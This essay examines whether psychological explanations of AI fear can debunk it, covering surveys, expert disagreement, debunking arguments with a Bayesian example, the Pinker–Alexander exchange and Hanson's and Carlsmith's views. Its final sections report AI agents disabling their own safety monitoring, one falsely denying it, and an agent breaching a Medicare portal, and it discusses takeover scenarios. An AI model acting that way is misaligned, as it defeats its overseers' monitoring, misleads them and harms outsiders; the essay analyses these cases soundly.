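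If Western stories about rebellious machines are responsible for the fear, it should be weaker where people grew up with other stories. At first sight, current surveys fit this prediction. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of 37 countries. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. In Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, only 10 percent of Americans described AI's current effect on society as positive, and 35 percent called it negative.

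However, Western countries differ from the rest in more than their stories. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that the countries that feared more for the future tended to be wealthy and to have many daily users of AI, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in rich countries may have more to lose from upheaval. The pattern is also weak evidence against Ernst Jentsch's idea that familiarity removes the feeling of the uncanny, though the worried people may not be the ones who use AI every day.

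Japan is the usual example of a culture that likes robots. In a 2007 study by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, 467 people from seven countries completed a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive, the Mexicans were the most negative, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants belonged to online communities for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the samples were not representative of their countries. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about tracing today's worry to a deep Western dread of machines. The United States is now among the more anxious countries about AI, and a culture's myths don't change that much in twenty years.

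### Why do experts disagree?

Experts also differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their views fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expect advanced systems to act as agents and develop a drive to preserve themselves.

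Field's explanation for this is intellectual, namely that many experts don't know the arguments. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field calls the connection strong, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers.

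It is also unclear whether knowing the arguments causes the concern. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, and about a tenth of Field's respondents work on it for a living. In an experiment, Field had each participant read one of four short texts, such as a warning by Stuart Russell or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings made no statistically significant difference to participants' opinions. However, one short text may be too little to change an expert's mind, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

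Only about 10 percent of the experts Field contacted replied. Their answers show how vague "concern" can be. 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Neither Field's survey nor the podcast study found that people who build AI are especially frightened, which we would expect if Teresa Heffernan is right that people in the AI industry displace their guilt onto rogue machines. Field's industry respondents, of whom there were only about 18, were slightly more inclined than the academics to call the risks overstated. On the podcast, guests with technical jobs in industry had about 46 percent lower odds than academics of reaching a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion. Jentsch would attribute this to familiarity, but their salaries might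 explain it too. Frightened engineers may also have left the industry, as Jacob Coxon did.

### What the two sides say

Koçak and colleagues wanted to know exactly where optimists and pessimists disagree. Two language models independently broke each podcast guest's argument into premises, and a third compared and merged the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for conflicting premises.

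About 40 percent of the underlying conflicts were over what causes what, and 26 percent were over forecasts. Existing facts accounted for 19 percent, values for 11 percent and definitions for 4 percent. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

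People rarely explain the fear of AI as a symptom of something else. In roughly a hundred arguments about existential risk, optimists attribute the warnings to male status anxiety once, compare them to a religion once, and say twice that a century of robot fiction has taught people to expect a takeover. In ten of the arguments, they say there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Pessimists explain their opponents' views psychologically slightly more often, attributing other people's calm to complacency, motivated reasoning or denial in six arguments.

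This may partly reflect the podcast's choice of guests, who are mostly scientists and technologists, with few literary critics or psychoanalysts. Koçak and colleagues also point out that they studied only the reasoning people express, which may differ from the reasoning that formed their opinions. A guest who feared AI because of an unconscious wish for punishment wouldn't give that wish as a reason, so researchers would need evidence that he doesn't supply himself to detect it.

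## Can explaining a fear show that it is mistaken?

If researchers did find that evidence and proved that the podcast guest fears AI because he unconsciously wants to be punished, they would have learned something about him, but AI might still be dangerous. Dismissing his belief because of its origin would be the *genetic fallacy*, which Geuss warned against. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. He was right about the ring, even though a dream is not evidence about a molecule.

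In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis named a common form of the fallacy in his essay "Bulverism". Its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, is five years old when he hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realises that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain their error. Lewis accepted psychological explanations of mistakes, but he thought critics should first show that there was a mistake to explain.

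Lewis gives the example of a man who has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money in the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, you have to check the figures yourself. The man's wishes matter only if the figures are wrong, in which case they may explain his mistake.

Physicists once checked a fear of extinction by calculation. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about AI, begins in 1945, when scientists preparing to test the first atomic bomb wondered whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so the physicists had to work out whether the reaction could keep itself going. They calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. A psychoanalyst could have found plenty of guilt in the men building the bomb, but that would not have shown whether the atmosphere could ignite.

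The physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence, so people who want to know whether to worry often have to decide whom to believe.

### When you can't check the figures

Lewis's advice works for someone who can check the man's accounts. If you can't see them and have only his word that he is rich, it is sensible to ask whether he would say so even if he weren't. Most of the public likewise can't check claims about AI and has to rely on what others say.

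A *debunking argument* challenges a belief by explaining what caused it. The philosopher Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) divides such arguments into two premises. The first is that a particular cause explains why someone holds a belief. The second is that this cause is "off track", meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. If both premises are true, the person's belief isn't justified, and the fact that they hold it gives nobody else a reason to share it.

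Another philosopher, Richard Joyce, imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that your own belief came entirely from such a pill, you should stop relying on that belief until you had checked a history book. But you shouldn't conclude that Napoleon won, and when you checked the book, you would read there that he lost.

The second premise separates a debunking argument from the genetic fallacy, and critics of AI fear often skip it. Many causes of fear are tied to real danger. People probably evolved a readiness to fear snakes partly because snakes killed some of our ancestors. To debunk the fear of AI, a critic has to name a cause and argue that it would have made people just as afraid of a harmless machine.

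### What an alarm is worth

A small calculation shows how much a debunking argument can achieve. Suppose that before hearing from any experts, you think there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. You expect experts to sound the alarm with a probability of 90 percent if it is dangerous and 10 percent if it isn't, and they do sound the alarm.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 worlds like yours, AI is dangerous in 100 and safe in 900. Experts sound the alarm in 90 of the dangerous worlds and 90 of the safe ones. Half of the worlds with an alarm are therefore dangerous, so hearing the alarm should raise your estimate of the danger from 10 percent to 50 percent.

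A critic might then persuade you that guilt, pride or a love of science fiction makes AI experts prone to false alarms. The table shows what happens as the chance of a false alarm rises.

| Chance of an alarm if AI is safe | Alarms in 100 dangerous worlds | Alarms in 900 safe worlds | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 90 | 540 | About 14% |
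| 0.9 | 90 | 810 | 10% |

If the critic convinces you that the figure is 0.6, the experts' alarm raises your estimate only to about 14 percent. That is a large effect, and anyone who had relied on the experts should take it seriously. But even a completely successful debunking, which shows that experts would be equally likely to sound the alarm whether or not AI is dangerous, leaves your estimate at the original 10 percent. To lower it further, the critic would have to show that experts are *more* likely to sound the alarm when AI is safe, which would be a very odd psychological tendency.

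Evidence that doesn't depend on the experts' word keeps its full weight. A chance of 14 percent means odds of one to six. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. The odds double to one to three, and your estimate rises to 25 percent. A critic who wants to prevent this has to find a fault in the experiment, because the experimenters' childhoods won't supply one. The takeover argument is similar, in that readers can judge its premises for themselves. (A reader who has done so shouldn't also count the experts' alarm at full value, since many of the experts are relying on the same argument.)

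These figures are invented, and the results depend heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who starts at one in a thousand will reach about 0.9 percent after a trustworthy alarm and 0.15 percent after a debunked one, and probably won't consider either an emergency. Much of the disagreement about AI probably comes from different starting estimates, and studying the people who sound the alarm won't settle it.

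Estimating the false-alarm rate also takes evidence, which could include how often experts have raised similar alarms about their own work and been wrong. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, partly because they feared creating new diseases. Research resumed under strict rules, which governments relaxed as the feared disasters did not happen. The atomic scientists dropped their fear of igniting the atmosphere after doing the calculations. We would learn more about the false-alarm rate from a good list of such cases than from the resemblance between a superintelligence and an angry God.

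The proposed cause also has to apply to the people whose alarm it is supposed to explain, and university researchers have much less of a commercial motive than executives do.

### Pinker and Alexander

Claims about AI and claims about people's minds became mixed up in an exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in autumn 2026. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He accused Pinker of making, or helping to spread, claims that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles", and that they are paranoid.

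In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate, which he thought would be a spectator sport. He apologised for any inadvertent offence but denied ever calling Alexander names. He still considered most of the doom scenarios preposterous, but wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

In 2015, Pinker traced stories of AI catastrophe to alpha-male psychology. He was explaining an idea by the minds of the people who hold it. Such an explanation need not be an insult or a refutation, but those people may well take it as an insult, because it treats their reasons as irrelevant, and other readers may take it as a refutation.

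The two men also disagree about AI itself. In his letter, Pinker objects that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only through observation and experiment.

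Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument does not need such a strong assumption. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and if models keep improving, they will at some point surpass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He adds that abilities tend to go together. Psychologists have found a general factor of ability in people, rats and other animals, and the AI models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

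Alexander's reply is convincing on whether a machine can be more intelligent than a person, but less convincing on the point about experiments. OpenAI's model could solve the Navier–Stokes problem by thinking because mathematics doesn't require experiments. A system planning a takeover would have to predict how soldiers, engineers and governments would respond, and it might have to try things out where people could notice. Defenders of the takeover argument can say that it would have an enormous record of human behaviour to learn from. How much that record would help is an empirical question, and neither man's character is relevant to it.

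Alexander also reviews Pinker's forecasts. By his account, Pinker already doubted in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at problems like adding one trophy to two. In 2023 he noted that chatbots couldn't tell that somebody who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 solved the trophy problem, and within a few years AI was solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations.

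This record is a fair reason to trust Pinker's forecasts less, just as a high false-alarm rate would be a reason to trust AI experts less. It doesn't refute his argument about experiments. Alexander's suggestion that Pinker is "just being stubborn" adds nothing, though Alexander does answer the argument before he brings up Pinker's honour.

Pinker's longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), came in November and opens with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and waits until people believe it is aligned. In 2030 it finds them in its way, releases a dozen biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

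Told like this, the forecast sounds absurd, and any one detailed story about the future is unlikely, because each added detail could turn out to be wrong. But the general claim that AI might kill everyone covers every way it could happen, so it is more probable than any single story. Mocking the drones doesn't refute that general claim. Readers should also be wary of being persuaded by the vividness of "AI 2027", since the details that make it vivid also make it less likely.

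Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, picks out Pinker's retort that such figures are "moods with decimal points". It also picks out a more substantial dispute, in which Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of such things. The table sorts some of the claims in the exchange by subject.

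| Claim | Subject | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| AI can learn about the world only by observation and experiment (Pinker) | AI | How well AI predicts people's behaviour from existing records |
| AI will remain dependent on people for chips and power (Pinker) | AI and the economy | How much of that work people turn over to machines |
| AI will become more intelligent than people (Alexander) | AI | The performance of later models |
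| Estimates of doom are "moods with decimal points" (Pinker) | Believers | How the same people's other forecasts turn out |
| Pinker is "just being stubborn" (Alexander) | A critic | Whether Pinker changes his forecasts when they fail |

Robbins complains that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are arguing about. Only the first three claims in the table bear on whether AI is dangerous, and a reader could assess them without knowing which man was frightened.

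### Descendants unlike us

The economist Robin Hanson also combines psychology with arguments about AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that people have a long history of "othering", or marking out groups for suspicion, exclusion or domination. He thinks we are now doing this to AIs, partly from prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly from fear of change. He adds that we know very little about future AIs, and that our fears expand to fill the gap.

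Hanson regards AIs as our descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that we should free them to adapt to their new worlds and choose what they will become. On this view, dreading AI is much like dreading that one's grandchildren will have strange customs.

Hanson adds economic and legal arguments to his psychological one. He expects many organisations to supply AIs and compete for customers, who will want systems that behave well. He also expects courts to hold suppliers liable for damage, so suppliers will test their systems carefully. He thinks self-interest does more than kindness to prevent violent revolutions among humans. Working adults could probably kill all the retired people and take their property. Hanson thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because whoever starts one such revolution may be the victim of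 the next. He argues that AIs would have the same reasons to behave.

He also has an economic argument against expecting a slave revolt by AIs. Because AIs are easy to copy, competition would keep their wages close to the cost of running them. Owning an AI's labour would therefore be worth little, and people could afford to free AIs before the AIs had a reason to rebel.

The idea of othering also contains an argument about coalitions. People who speak of "the AIs" taking over may be assuming that AIs would all be on the same side. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight, but they have never tried, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. If AIs were just as divided, many takeover stories would fail. This is a serious objection, but it is weaker if the AIs are thousands of copies of a single system, because the copies might share a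 goal.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined Hanson's case in a 2024 series of essays, "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". As Carlsmith roughly reconstructs it, Hanson argues that worried people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder people and to make the future worthless. Hanson claims that AIs are no more likely to do either, so the extra fear must be favouritism towards our own group.

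Set out this way, the argument depends on its middle step. If AIs are more likely than future humans to kill people, fearing them more isn't prejudice. Hanson therefore can't use the prejudice to show that AIs are safe. He has to establish that they are about as safe as future humans before he can treat the fear as irrational and explain it.

Carlsmith still takes the accusation of othering seriously. He agrees that warnings about AI express fear of an uncontrolled other, and that such fears have often led people to do terrible things. But he points out that some differences deserve fear. If Bob likes murder and you don't, you are right to be afraid when Bob gains power. Carlsmith also observes that people like Yudkowsky are generally willing to care about the welfare of a sentient machine even though it is made of silicon, which counts against the idea that they are repelled by machine minds.

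Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the fact that developers will train AIs to fit into a human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have values like ours. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting people if AIs held most of the power to enforce them. Laws protect retired people partly because the police and the army would take their side.

Hanson also argues that human values will change beyond recognition even without AI. He attributes past changes more to competition and circumstance than to people reasoning their way to better values, so our distant human descendants may seem as alien to us as any machine. Carlsmith replies that if those descendants would create a world we considered worthless even after careful thought, we should worry about them too, rather than stop worrying about AI.

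Carlsmith is uncomfortable with where this leads, because it seems to justify controlling what future generations value. People today are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. He thinks people who want to align AI should feel this discomfort too. He can believe that the fear of AI might lead people to seize too much control and still think the danger is real.

### Explaining the calm

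Hanson's own optimism would be easy to explain psychologically. He begins his article about mind children by saying that he is 63 and a little disappointed that the future is not as good as science fiction had led him to expect. He thinks hesitation and fear have held back nuclear energy, genetic engineering and other technologies, and that we would otherwise have flying cars. A hostile reader could say that he wants AI to arrive before he dies. Pinker defended progress in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which could give him a motive to reject the idea that it might kill everyone. Alexander has put his name to a dramatic forecast and would look foolish if nothing happened.

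Money can explain calm as well as alarm, as Johnston argued about the backlash against AI safety. The earlier calculation also applies to calm. Suppose the experts had stayed calm. With the original figures, they would do so in 10 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 810 of the 900 safe ones, so your estimate should fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Now suppose disavowal or a good salary would keep them calm half the time even if AI were dangerous. They would then stay calm in 50 of the dangerous worlds, and your estimate should fall only to about 6 percent. Debunking either calm or alarm therefore moves the estimate back towards 10 percent.

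The two sides' motives don't necessarily cancel out. A scientist who works for a tobacco company and one who works for a hospital may both have careers to protect, but the first has a much stronger incentive to understate the harms of smoking. Anyone who wants to discount one side more heavily needs evidence about how strong the incentives are and how many people they affect.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus judged his testimony more carefully than most people did. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the extinction warning as an absurd fantasy. But he also defends Coxon against people who called him a Democratic operative without real evidence, or who spread falsehoods about how long he had worked at Anthropic. Marcus thinks that Coxon, after about three years at Anthropic and another company, could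 reliably report what many employees there believe, but that other things he said were speculation or beyond his expertise.

Duncan argues that the rationalist community's history of abuse and race science matters now that its former members want the public to trust them about AI. If he is right about the history, the public has a reason to rely less on these former members' judgement and to look for other sources.

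### Is the machine still fiction?

Psychological explanations of a fear are most attractive when the feared thing seems harmless or doesn't exist. Freud's example of displacement is a child's fear of horses, and an analyst would have had much less to explain if a horse had just kicked the child.

Several critics of AI fear reason in this way, and their case depends on how capable AI is. Heffernan traces the fear to fiction, and Luccioni and LaCroix call the feared machine fictional. The 2016 talk from Idle Words describes the computer that takes over the world as a staple of science fiction. (It then sets out the premises of Bostrom's argument one at a time, beginning with the observation that thinking minds exist, which is a better way to dispute it.)

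By late 2026, part of what these critics had called fiction existed. AI systems could solve mathematical problems that had defeated the best human specialists, and companies were letting them act on the internet with little supervision. Critics can no longer assume that very capable machines do not exist and that fear of them must therefore be about something else.

A machine that can overpower humanity doesn't exist yet, and solving the Navier–Stokes problem is a long way from defeating an army. Critics can still say that people who fear such a machine are afraid of something imaginary. They also need a reason to think that it will never exist, because people who feared nuclear war in 1944 were afraid of something imaginary too.

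Other criticisms depend much less on the state of the technology. Chiang's complaint that companies pursue growth without asking whether it is good applies at least as well to a company with highly capable AI as to one with weak AI. Better AI would not affect Cave's history of how people have used intelligence to justify power either. Zupančič's idea of disavowal becomes more useful as the danger grows.

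### What OpenAI's agents did

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later the company described two more recent cases, covered in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" persistence taken too far, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

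This evidence supports two parts of the takeover argument: that training can produce behaviour the developers didn't want, and that agents may interfere with supervision during an ordinary task. The evidence doesn't depend on what anyone says about their fears, because the agents would have behaved the same way if no AI researcher had been afraid.

The cases fall far short of showing that AI will cause human extinction. The agents may have misunderstood their instructions. Language models also produce false statements about what they have done without any plan to deceive, so the denial doesn't prove that there was such a plan. Nothing in these reports suggests that the agents wanted lasting power or could have kept it. OpenAI found out what they had done, although it could only publish the cases it had found. We also can't tell whether 19 cases is a lot without knowing how many tasks the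 agents carried out.

We would expect some incidents of this kind even if AI were merely unreliable. Suppose such incidents were 95 percent likely if AI is seriously dangerous and 70 percent likely if it isn't. Someone who put the probability of serious danger at 14 percent after discounting the experts' alarm should then raise it to about 18 percent. Critics may dispute the 70 percent, but they would then be arguing about software, which is better than arguing about its makers' unconscious minds.

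Many sceptics accept that the incidents happened. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan discusses with Lehmann what the incidents did and didn't show, and he still thinks the people who predict doom are mistaken. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent that breached a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. He concludes that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the companies' fixation on "a coming machine god" is making it worse.

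Korman is right that a break-in at a health portal is a security failure and that companies should treat it as one. But the mundane and extraordinary dangers may require some of the same precautions. Giving an agent only the access it needs, and monitoring it with a system it can't alter, would help against a careless program as well as a scheming one. A company that can't yet do this reliably has a problem whichever danger is greater.

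The Medicare breach also bears on Hanson's argument. He expected companies to monitor their AIs closely, and thought that the companies and their customers would suffer most of the harm from any mistakes, but the victim in this case was an outsider. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the breach happened in June and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Hanson had allowed that governments might need to extend liability law where an AI's failures hurt outsiders more than the organisation that made it, and this breach looks like a case for doing so.

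Later agents will provide better evidence. If OpenAI fixes the causes it finds and more capable agents interfere with their monitoring less often, Hanson and Pinker will have a stronger case that ordinary incentives and engineering can keep AI safe. If more capable agents interfere more often, or hide their interference better after developers have trained them not to interfere, the takeover argument will look stronger, whatever first made people fear a takeover.
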